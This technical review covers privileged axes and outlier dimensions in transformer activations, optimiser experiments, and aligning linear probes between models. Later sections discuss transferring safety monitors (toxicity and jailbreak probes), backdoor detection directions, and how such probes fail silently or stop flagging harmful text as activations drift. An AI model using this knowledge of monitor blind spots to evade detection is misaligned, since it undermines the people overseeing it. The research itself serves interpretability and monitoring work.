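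The choice of k also matters. Nalagatla and colleagues ran sparse probes on two dictionaries of features instead of on units. One consisted of their sign patterns, and the other came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each activation vector with a few directions from a large collection. With one feature, accuracy was 89.1% for the autoencoder's dictionary and 83.7% for the sign patterns. With 50 features, the two were nearly equal, at 94.4% and 94.6%. Comparing native and rotated axes only at k = 50 could likewise miss a real difference.

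De Varda and colleagues avoided choosing k by fitting ridge regression to all the units, after standardising each one. They measured how unevenly the probe's weights were distributed using kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In all 12 models, the weights were distributed more unevenly across the native axes than across random ones, both for the yes-or-no features and for the ratings.

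This supports axis-aligned codes more strongly than the matching score does, because it also detects features that several units share. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such concentration could help a model by keeping different features on different units, so that they interfere less with each other.

Alternatively, a few units with unusually large variance may dominate the probes for every feature. Standardising does not rule this out because, apart from the effect of the penalty, it multiplies each unit's weight by the unit's standard deviation. A unit that varies 20 times as much as the others therefore gets a large weight even if its original weight was ordinary. The axes would still be special, but features that depend on the same few units would probably interfere more with each other. Comparing the most heavily weighted units across unrelated features, such as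 grammar and pleasantness, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

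## Training experiments on the origin of privileged axes

Almost nothing in a transformer's architecture privileges the axes of the residual stream, so the native advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Most experiments suggest that the Adam optimizer is one cause, but not the only one.

### Rotating a transformer without changing its output

Each layer reads the stream x through a matrix W_in and adds its result back through another matrix, W_out. To rotate the stream by R, replace every W_out with RW_out and every W_in with W_inRᵀ. The matrix that turns tokens into vectors changes like W_out, and the final readout changes like W_in. The stream now holds Rx, and each layer receives

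(W_inRᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x,

which is exactly what it received before. The final readout undoes the rotation in the same way, so the model gives every token its old score, although all the coordinates of the stream have changed.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the stream before it enters each layer, complicate this. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length, and rotation preserves length. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which a rotation can change. For example, subtracting the mean turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), but rotating (2, 0) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 1.41), and subtracting the mean then leaves (0, 0).

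Both kinds of layer usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale. In a finished model, one can fold these scales into the next matrix and then rotate as before. During training, however, they are separate parameters, one per axis. The simplest case is therefore RMSNorm with a single learned scale, which treats all axes alike throughout training.

An MLP's hidden units can't be rotated in this way because of their activation function. But rotating the stream doesn't change their activations, so the stream doesn't necessarily have privileged axes just because the MLP does.

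This symmetry does not determine which of the equivalent networks training will find. If the random initial weights are equally likely in every orientation and each update rotates with the gradient, training is equally likely to produce a network or any rotated copy of it. No axis-sensitive readout can then favour the native axes on average. Gaussian initial weights meet the first condition, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) meets the second. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) makes the same point about a trained linear map that can absorb a rotation. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, preserves the symmetry, while Adam and uniformly distributed initial weights break it.

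### Outlier dimensions and kurtosis

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size on each.

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues reproduced these outlier dimensions in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 units in its residual stream. They counted a value as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 units produced at least one outlier over a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

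To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis. For a vector with coordinates hᵢ and mean m, this is

average of (hᵢ − m)⁴ / [average of (hᵢ − m)²]².

They calculated kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged it over many tokens. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails give higher values. (The previous section reported excess kurtosis for probe weights, which subtracts 3.) In a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a bell curve, and so do the coordinates of a sum of such directions. So if every feature had a random direction, the kurtosis should be 3.

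Kurtosis was far above 3 on the native axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the heavy tails depend on the choice of axes.

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few large values. If a vector has 1,280 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, setting one to 20 raises its kurtosis from 3 to about 74. High kurtosis therefore shows that at least one axis is unusual, but it doesn't show how many are. Elhage and colleagues also point out that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary.

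### Two explanations that Elhage and colleagues rejected

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the privileged axes, so Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale. The new model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Numerical precision was another possible cause of privileged axes. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features on different units. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating the trained model, as in the derivation above. Its test loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by much less than it varies between random seeds.

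They then trained two new models with rotations built in. One applied the same fixed rotation to the activations whenever a layer wrote to the stream, and its inverse whenever a layer read from it. The other used a different random rotation for every read and write. Both models learned as well as the original, which is hard to explain if the network needs particular axes for numerical reasons.

In both models, the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3. But in the model with a shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the coordinates of the model's weights, just before they entered an MLP. With independent rotations, only small tails appeared at that point, mostly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues infer that the layers build up the outliers together, which requires a common set of axes.

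The shared-rotation result is the most informative because it separates the axes of the residual stream from those of the weights, and the outliers align with the weights' axes. Adam keeps separate statistics for each stored weight, so it is a plausible cause. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to it only provisionally, because they had not changed the optimiser.

### Changing the optimiser

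Training the same model with Adam and with SGD directly tests whether the optimizer produces privileged axes. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis passed 100 under Adam but stayed at about 0 under SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimisers on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, which modifies Adam but leaves the network architecture unchanged. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's statistics and step in those rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back before updating the weights.

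All the models in the table used RMSNorm with a single scale and a modified attention function called softmax-1. Ordinary attention weights must sum to 1, so an attention head that finds nothing relevant often puts its weight on the first token. Softmax-1 lets the weights sum to less than 1, so the head can give every token close to zero weight. Perplexity measures errors in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

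| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as many steps | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

RMSProp, which scales each weight's step much as Adam does but has no momentum, also produced outliers. SGD with momentum reached a better perplexity than Adam, so poor training can't explain its low kurtosis. OrthoAdam is the cleanest comparison because it differs from Adam only in the axes it uses for its statistics. The two were trained for the same length and reached nearly the same perplexity.

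But OrthoAdam didn't prevent outliers on its own. Kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 188 with LayerNorm, and to 381 with an RMSNorm that had a separate scale for each unit. The earlier test with LayerNorm had shown that outliers can arise without per-unit scales when Adam trains the model, but it left open whether per-unit scales also contribute. Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that these scales can produce outliers even when Adam's statistics no longer favour the native axes.

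Attention matters too. Restoring the ordinary attention function raised OrthoAdam's kurtosis to 323. Kaul and colleagues nevertheless describe the outliers and the heavy attention to the first token as unrelated. Longer runs, in which they measured the kurtosis of later tokens separately, don't fully support this:

| Model with 130 million parameters | Adam | Adam with softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | OrthoAdam with softmax-1 |
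|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 141.5 | 144.2 | 20.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 | 170.0 | 181.2 | 169.5 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, changing the optimiser removed most of the excess by itself. In Llama 2, neither change helped without the other.

The paper's headline result is a fall in first-token kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 in a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters. For later tokens, kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0. A vector's kurtosis can't exceed its number of coordinates, here 2,048, so a value of 1,657 means that a single coordinate accounts for at least 80% of the first-token vector's variation around its mean, on average across layers.

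### Larger models and other optimisers

Researchers have tested ways to prevent outliers in larger models because outliers interfere with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found that SOAP, an optimiser that doesn't simply scale each weight separately, greatly reduced outliers, as did a transformer block without normalisation layers. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters.

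In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters using an optimiser called Muon. Muon computes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of a weight matrix's running gradient and uses UVᵀ as the update, so if the gradient rotates, the update rotates with it.

After 100 billion tokens of training, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon. The Muon run still used Adam for the token embeddings, which write directly to the residual stream. When Muon was used for the embeddings as well, excess kurtosis was 361. Park and colleagues reached 0.04 while keeping Adam for the embeddings, by changing the architecture in two ways. They gave each normalisation layer a single scale, and they inserted learned matrices after the embeddings and before the final readout so that outliers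 in the embeddings could spread over many units.

Average benchmark scores were 41.4 for this model and 41.5 for the Adam model, so outliers don't seem necessary for good performance. A longer run, on a trillion tokens, also produced no outliers. The outlier-free model still concentrated its attention on particular tokens, which suggests that this concentration doesn't have to produce outliers.

I think these results support a qualified version of the Adam hypothesis. Adam's separate scaling of each weight can create outliers even when the normalisation layers have no per-unit scales. But changing the optimiser for most of a model's weights may not remove the outliers if other parts of the model still favour the native axes.

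### How Adam depends on its coordinates

Adam can update two networks differently from the first step even when they compute the same function. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in each pair computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order, but one had a rotation applied to the queries and keys in each attention head. As a baseline for rounding errors, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million.

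Under Adam, the scores of the rotated pairs differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as those of the baseline pairs. By the end, the products of their query and key matrices were 56% apart. These products would have stayed equal to each other if the optimiser's updates had rotated along with the weights. The rotated pairs drifted no further apart than the baseline pairs under SGD, or under a version of Adam that used one shared scale for all weights, so the divergence comes from scaling each weight separately, not from adaptive step sizes in general. Singh rotated queries and keys rather than the residual stream, and the experiment doesn't show what kind of axes Adam privileges.

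Adam also seems to benefit from the usual coordinates. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates and rotated its steps back, much as OrthoAdam does. When the rotation mixed all of a model's weights together, training slowed by 16% for a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and by 96% for a small vision transformer, but hardly changed for ResNet-50. This is compatible with the success of the rotated models that Elhage and colleagues trained, because rotating the residual stream never mixes weights from different matrices. GPT-2 trained faster in coordinates based on the singular vectors of its gradients than in the usual ones.

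Narrower rotations hint at where the axes matter. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same unit did no harm, but mixing the weights that leave the same unit slowed training. When a matrix writes to the residual stream, the weights leaving one of its input units go to every unit of the stream, so mixing them is like rotating the stream's axes. But Maes and colleagues also applied these rotations to other matrices, so the slowdown may have come from elsewhere.

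de Varda and colleagues propose a route through the same kind of matrix. Adam scales each of the weights that carry an MLP's output into the stream separately. If one unit of the stream receives most of its input from a few MLP units, it may inherit their responses. MLP units have privileged axes and can develop similar responses in separately trained models, so units of the stream might do so as well. This would explain why axes recur across models, which outliers alone would not, but de Varda and colleagues have not tested it.

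### Unusual axes and what a probe can read

A unit with extreme activations may contain no information that a probe can use. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same units had outliers for every input, and suspect that these units are by-products of the optimiser and represent no meaningful feature. That is plausible, though a unit whose activation is always large could still vary informatively around its average.

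The earlier example with 4,096 units shows that kurtosis can miss an axis that carries information and can rise because of one that carries none. When the signal is on one unit, that unit alone classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly, yet the average kurtosis is about 3.00, because a shift of 2 on one coordinate out of 4,096 barely affects it. Adding 20 to a different unit on every input raises kurtosis to about 35, but this adds no information, and a probe's bias term can cancel it.

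The optimiser experiments don't yet explain the native advantage in unit matching. The matching score uses correlations, which ignore the average size of a unit's activations. The advantage grows during Pythia's training, as expected if the optimiser caused it, but many other things also change during training. A direct test would train pairs of models with Adam and with OrthoAdam, keep a single normalisation scale and softmax-1 in both, and compare how much rotation lowers the matching score.

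Refitted probes could not settle this question if rotation does not affect how they are trained. Rotating an Adam-trained model as described above lowers its kurtosis to about 3 without changing its output, and such a probe, refitted to each version, scores exactly the same on both. Probes trained with Adam may score differently. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) found that even small rotations of the data can change which linear classifier Adam reaches.

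## Carrying probes between separately trained models

When a researcher rotates a model's activations, a realigned or refitted probe can always recover its old accuracy, as a matter of algebra. Comparing two models trained from different random weights is more informative, because nobody chose the transformation between them. There may be no rotation, or even linear map, that turns one model's representation into the other's, so finding one would be an empirical result. Lee and Kondor's theorem on output-equivalent models doesn't settle whether such a map exists, because separately trained models never agree exactly and the proof covers only the final layer.

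### Fixed, realigned and refitted probes

A researcher who wants to use model A's probe on model B can realign it using a map between the two models' representations. The map is unknown, so the researcher estimates it by running both models on the same inputs, without using labels for the probed property. The researcher then compares the realigned probe's performance on B with that of a fixed probe, which is applied unchanged, and a refitted probe, which is trained again on B.

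| Fixed | Realigned | Refitted | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The models share coordinates, at least along the probe's direction |
| Fails | Works | Works | The models share geometry but not coordinates |
| Fails | Fails | Works | B has the property, but the estimated map misses its direction |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A linear probe can't read the property in B |

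A probe trained on one model often works without retraining on another model with a common ancestor. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to models produced by further training of those bases. On the main test set, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Tsatsos also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with hidden backdoors, in which a detection direction transferred between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

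A fixed probe can fail on a second model even if both models have the same units, because the units may come in a different order. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares image classifiers trained from different random seeds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, units with the same number in two networks had an average correlation of 0.005, which rose to 0.902 after a rotation fitted on separate images. Networks of this design tend to have privileged axes, so many units may have had close counterparts with different numbers.

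The pattern in the table's second row could therefore come from a code on a few units or from one spread over the whole layer. Restricting the kind of map allowed between the models helps distinguish the two. If reordering the units and flipping some signs carries probes across as well as a rotation does, individual units recur across the models. If a rotation is needed, the models share distances and angles but not axes. If only a general linear map works, they share geometry in the looser sense.

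Some agreement may also come from the task. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (Truong and Phan, 2026) studies a late stage of training in which a classifier's class averages become equally spaced. Any two sets of ten equally spaced points match after a rotation and a change of scale, whatever else the networks have learned. This could account for part of the 0.902.

### Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

The standard way to estimate a rotation between two models is orthogonal Procrustes alignment:

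1. Run both models on the same inputs. Store A's activation vectors as the rows of a matrix X and B's as the rows of Y. Both layers must have the same number of units, d.
2. Subtract each unit's mean, separately in each model.
3. Compute M = YᵀX, a d × d table in which row i, column j shows how strongly unit i of B varies with unit j of A.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ and set Q = UVᵀ.
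5. Check how closely Q maps A's activations onto B's for inputs that played no part in the fit.

The decomposition finds d pairs of directions, vᵢ in A and uᵢ in B, and a strength σᵢ for each pair. The total squared distance between A's rotated activations and B's activations is a constant minus twice

σ₁(u₁·Qv₁) + σ₂(u₂·Qv₂) + … + σ_d(u_d·Qv_d).

Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so none of these dot products can exceed 1. Setting Q = UVᵀ maps every vᵢ to uᵢ and makes every dot product equal to 1, so no other orthogonal matrix fits better.

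A probe with weights w and bias b on model A then has weights Qw on model B. Its bias becomes b + w·μ_A − (Qw)·μ_B, where μ_A and μ_B are the models' mean activation vectors. Truong and Phan make the same correction when they move a classifier's final layer between networks. Centring may matter less for some purposes. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) aligns models that represent both images and text. It reports that centring mainly improved the match between individual pairs of vectors and hardly affected retrieval by class.

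The held-out check is essential because a rotation can fit noise. In a layer with 4,096 units, 100 random vectors of equal length are nearly perpendicular, so some rotation will match them to another 100 unrelated vectors with a squared error of about 1%. That rotation will be useless on new inputs.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists requirements that limit Procrustes alignment, including equal dimensions, a linear relationship and some way of pairing examples.

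### Moving feature dictionaries between seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) used Procrustes alignment to carry sparse autoencoders, rather than probes, between small transformers trained from different seeds. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector with a few directions from a large dictionary. For each feature, its encoder computes a weighted sum of the units, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. Before that last step, each feature is a fixed linear readout. These readouts are not supervised probes, however, because their weights are trained to reconstruct activations rather than to predict a label.

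McCann measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse.

| Models | Dictionary unchanged | After one fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers trained on bracket sequences | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m, nine seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The ranges cover different seeds and positions in the network. In Pythia-70m, the unchanged dictionary did worse than predicting the mean at every position from the third layer's output onwards.

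This is strong evidence that the seeds share much of their geometry, but a high explained variance is easy to get. In related bracket models, McCann found that a dictionary also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that aligns only the main directions of variation could therefore produce much of the score.

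The activity of individual features is more relevant to a probe than reconstruction is. McCann fed both models' activations into the same encoder and, for each feature, correlated the two sets of outputs across tokens. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Even after rotation, only 15% to 51% of features had correlations above 0.5. A single rotation thus restored most of the reconstruction but much less of the activity of individual features.

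The work is a single-author preprint on small models, so it needs replication. Procrustes alignment always returns an orthogonal matrix, so the exact orthogonality of the fitted matrices, which McCann points out, isn't evidence about the models. Comparison with an unrestricted linear map would be more informative.

### Are the rotations uniformly random?

McCann also claims that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. If they were exactly random, matching units between seeds would work no better on the native axes than on rotated ones. But de Varda and colleagues found that matching worked slightly better on the native axes between seeds of Pythia, including at the 70-million-parameter size.

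McCann's main tests could not have detected an effect like this. One test measures the distance between the rotation Q and the identity matrix I, the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. For a d × d rotation,

distance² = 2d − 2 × (sum of Q's diagonal entries).

For a random rotation of 512 units, this gives a distance of about 32.00, and McCann measured an average of 31.99. But the diagonal only compares units with the same index. If two models had exactly the same units in random order, one unit on average would keep its index and the distance would be about 31.97, so even models with perfectly shared axes would pass as randomly rotated.

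The other test compares the eigenvalues of Q, which show the angles by which Q turns different planes, with those of random rotations. A reordering consists of cycles, and a cycle of k units has k evenly spaced angles, so the angles of a reordering are also almost uniformly distributed. For a random reordering of 512 units, the gap between this distribution and a uniform one would typically be about 0.01, but McCann's comparison for a single pair of models would need a gap of about 0.06 to reject uniformity at the usual 5% level.

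McCann searched directly for reorderings. The nearest one was 29.6 from the fitted rotation, which rules out a pure reordering but not a slight tendency towards one. A uniformly random rotation of this size should be about 29.8 or 29.9 from its nearest reordering, depending on whether the search allows sign flips, so the measured distance is, if anything, slightly smaller than expected by chance. I wouldn't rely on such a small gap without running the same search on simulated rotations, but it doesn't contradict de Varda and colleagues.

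Directions with little variance create another problem. In the Procrustes sum, a pair of directions with a small σᵢ has almost no effect on the fit, so noise can determine how the rotation matches them. If activations varied mainly along 50 of 512 directions, the other 462 could look random even if the important 50 were well aligned. Both of McCann's main tests weight all 512 directions equally. When a dataset doesn't vary at all along some directions, the fit doesn't determine how the rotation acts on them. Truong and Phan randomised this undetermined part of their rotations and measured the effect on the transferred classifier's outputs. They concluded that the undetermined part did not explain their main result.

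One of McCann's results is also hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Before any alignment, each decoder direction in one seed's dictionary had a close match in another's, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. With 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates, but rotating a model's activations should rotate both. Shared starting weights for the dictionaries might explain the match if many features barely moved during training. Training the dictionaries from independent starting weights would test this.

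I think the axes of separately trained language models are probably mostly unrelated, with a weak tendency to recur that McCann's tests were poorly suited to finding.

### Linear maps between model families

Models from different families often have layers of different widths, which rules out both a fixed probe and a simple rotation. Researchers can instead use ridge regression to predict A's activations from B's. If the fitted map is h_A ≈ Mh_B + c, the score of A's probe is approximately

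w·(Mh_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·c + b,

so the weights for B are Mᵀw. This requires no inverse, and M need not be square.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used such maps to move probes for truthfulness and sentiment among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. In all 12 combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. If the target's probe scored 0.97, for example, the transferred one would score between 0.88 and 0.93. On a scale that measures the separation between classes, the transferred probes kept 65–79%. The AUROC percentages are higher partly because the probes scored near the maximum AUROC.

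The maps themselves were much less accurate, explaining 48–70% of the variance on neutral text and only 13–47% on the texts used to test the probes. A probe can therefore transfer well even when the map fails to capture much of the representation.

This kind of realignment is close to refitting the probe on B. Ridge regression predicts each of A's units separately, with the same penalty, so the weights Mᵀw are exactly those of a ridge probe trained on B to reproduce the scores of A's probe on the same texts. Such a probe can succeed whenever B linearly encodes what A's probe measures, even if the models share little else. A rotation is a stricter test because the same matrix must fit every direction without stretching any of them.

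Sadeghi and Becker's results are still informative because they fitted the maps on ordinary Wikipedia text, which is quite different from the true and false answers to trick questions and the restaurant-style reviews they tested the probes on. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that one model's classifier also works on another model's embeddings, but it uses task labels to fit the map, which makes this even more like a refit.

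Linear maps also carry probes between models of different sizes within a family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that, on average across eight classification datasets, probes trained on Pythia-70m and moved to Pythia-160m without retraining were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160m.

A few comparisons suggest that a rotation can be enough. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* cites work by Csiszárik and colleagues in which rotations aligned the later layers of convolutional networks from different seeds as accurately as general linear maps did. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares rotations with ridge maps for moving word directions between language models from different families. It derives these directions from the Jacobian, which describes how small changes to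 an activation vector affect the output. Rotations did at least as well as ridge maps in 49 of 56 late-layer cases, measured by how often the transferred direction ranked the intended word first. This supports shared geometry in the strict sense, at least for directions tied to the output. However, a rotation has fewer free parameters than a general linear map, so rotations may have done better in some comparisons because they overfit less.

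### Safety probes without new labels

Lee and Kondor restrict the alignment to the part of each representation that a set of probes can detect. Suppose the weights of k probes form the rows of a matrix W. Adding a vector v to an activation changes none of the probe scores if Wv = 0. Lee and Kondor treat activations that differ only by such a vector as the same point, which gives a space with at most k dimensions that they call the probe-visible quotient. For example, if two probes on a three-unit layer have weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third unit affects neither score and the quotient is a plane.

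Lee and Kondor compute coordinates for this space by taking the singular value decomposition of W and keeping the directions whose singular values are not close to zero. They prove that if the probes on two models can produce the same family of scores, the two quotient spaces are identical up to a change of coordinates. This holds even if the models' full activation vectors have different lengths and the parts that the probes cannot detect have nothing in common.

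The test used 11 probes trained on Qwen-7B and aligned the quotients of different models by ridge regression on unlabelled texts. Labels from the target models were used only to evaluate the transferred probes. The last column gives results for an untrained network with random weights.

| Property | Qwen-7B (source) | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
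| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

All scores are AUROCs. The untrained network is a useful control because its activations still contain information about the words in the input. Its low scores suggest that the transfers depend on something the target models learned, although the evidence is weaker for harmful content. For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as new ones trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model.

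The jailbreaking probe worked well on the smaller Qwen model but poorly on Mistral-7B, and a user without labels from Mistral-7B might not discover this. Lee and Kondor therefore describe the transfer as partial and recommend further validation before anyone relies on a transferred monitor.

Probes are harder to transfer when their properties were not used to build the quotient. In another experiment, Lee and Kondor built the quotient from eight probes and left out three related properties. They then transferred probes for those three properties to Mistral-7B, either through the quotient or through a linear map fitted to the full activations.

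| Property left out | Share of its direction covered by the quotient | AUROC through the quotient | AUROC through the full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Sexually explicit content | 2.0% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Harmful content overall | 12.4% | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Lee and Kondor regard the quotient's lower scores as an advantage because they show that the original probes did not cover these properties. In a larger test, they count a "silent failure" when the quotient covers less than 5% of a property's direction but the full map still reaches an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three target models. With the set of 11 probes, this happened for 24% of properties. I think "failure" is the wrong word, since the transferred probes worked, although the user had no way to know this without labels.

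The full map's success is the more interesting result for the question of shared geometry, because it shows that the models correspond beyond the properties in the original set. The coverage figure is only a rough guide because, like the cosine between two probes, it can change when the activations are stretched and the probes realigned, unless it is already 100%.

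## Fixed and refitted probes over time

Two checkpoints of one network have the same units in the same order, so a researcher can apply an old probe to a later checkpoint without aligning the two first. If the old probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, the representation may have rotated, but several other changes produce the same pattern.

### Drift without loss of information

The networks that Lee studied are linear, so their behavior can be derived exactly with algebra. A 32-unit network receives an input of +1.5 or −1.5 and passes a noisy trace of it to a 16-unit store. The connection closes after 24 steps, and from then on each step only multiplies the store's state by a fixed invertible matrix.

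Let p be the change in the store's average state per unit of input, and Σ the covariance of the noise. The information about the input is J = p·Σ⁻¹p. If the later steps together multiply the state by A, then p becomes Ap and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so the information becomes

(Ap)·(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Ap) = p·Σ⁻¹p.

A cancels, so J stays the same however long the store runs.

Lee trained a probe at step 128 and tested it at four other steps between 64 and 4,096. With one type of input network, the fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.772 to 0.503, while a refitted probe scored 0.775. With the other type, the fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.514, while a refitted probe scored 0.713. Realigning a separately fitted probe with the inverse transpose of A restored its original scores to within 10⁻¹⁴.

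When the connection stayed open, noise kept entering the store. Between steps 64 and 4,096, J fell by a factor of more than 100, and the accuracy of even a decoder suited to the current state fell towards chance.

Representations can also drift without loss in networks that perform a task. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks. The second layer of such a network can cancel any invertible map of the hidden activations, as in Cain's experiments. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among weights that solve the same task equally well. A linear decoder trained on the initial hidden activations quickly got worse, although the network's function never changed.

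If the weights must also be as small as possible, the training data fix every dot product between activation vectors, so such drift can only rotate or reflect the activations. Without that constraint, almost any arrangement is possible, and Braun and colleagues found a solution whose hidden activations form a picture of an elephant. Stable behaviour is therefore not evidence of stable geometry. However, these random walks only show what can happen, and ordinary training may move a network much less freely.

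### Reinforcement learning on a coding reward

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, made the comparison on public checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, from reinforcement learning that rewarded it for writing correct code. Each test prompt lists pairs of words, adds some distracting text and asks for the partner of one word. A logistic regression probe predicts the correct partner from the residual stream at the end of the question.

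| Probe | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Refitted | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

Refitting recovered 0.078 of the fixed probe's loss of 0.150, leaving 0.072 unrecovered. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this split does not divide the change into rotation and information loss.

The 0.072 decline does not necessarily mean that information was lost, since a probe refitted on limited data may perform worse than the best linear probe. The decline also may not be robust, because another analysis in the same paper found no detectable trend in a refitted probe's accuracy during this training run.

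The 0.078 is no better as a measure of rotation. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the class means are at +2 and −2 and the probe is 97.7% accurate, each of the following changes brings the fixed probe down to 85%:

| Change after fitting | Fixed probe's accuracy | Fixed probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal turns by 59 degrees | 85% | 0.93 | 97.7% |
| All activations shift by 1.5 along the probe's direction | 85% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
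| All activations shrink by 13%, with their mean 10 from the origin | 85% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| Noise from another unit leaks into the signal's direction | 85% | 0.93 | 97.7% |
| A quiet direction with an accidental weight becomes noisy | 85% | 0.93 | 97.7% |
| Independent noise along the signal nearly doubles | 85% | 0.93 | 85% |

Shifting or shrinking the activations changes every score in the same way, so the inputs keep their ranking and AUROC doesn't change. Only the threshold becomes wrong, and a new bias corrects it. Ravulapalli and Chadha report accuracy, which depends on the threshold, so misplaced thresholds could account for part of their gap.

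The leak adds 1.65 times the other unit's activation to the coordinate that carries the signal. This changes the covariance but not the class means, and it adds noise to the fixed probe's output. A refitted probe removes this noise completely by subtracting the other unit's activation.

The accidental weight is a form of overfitting. Suppose one direction contains only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a probe fitted to limited data gives it a weight of 1.5. This hardly matters at first, as accuracy is still 97.6%. If the direction's standard deviation later grows to 1.1, accuracy falls to 85%, even though the signal hasn't moved. A probe fitted to more data at the start might have avoided the problem.

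*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a fixed probe that stopped flagging harmful text because the activations had moved across its decision boundary, although the two classes were still separable.

### Dividing the gap with realigned probes

Realigning a probe can separate these causes, because the researcher chooses which changes of coordinates the realignment can undo. For the Olmo checkpoints, one could estimate four maps between the base model and a later checkpoint, and test the original probe after realigning it with each. The first map would allow only a shift. The second would also allow a uniform change of scale, the third would add a rotation, estimated by Procrustes alignment, and the fourth would allow any linear transformation.

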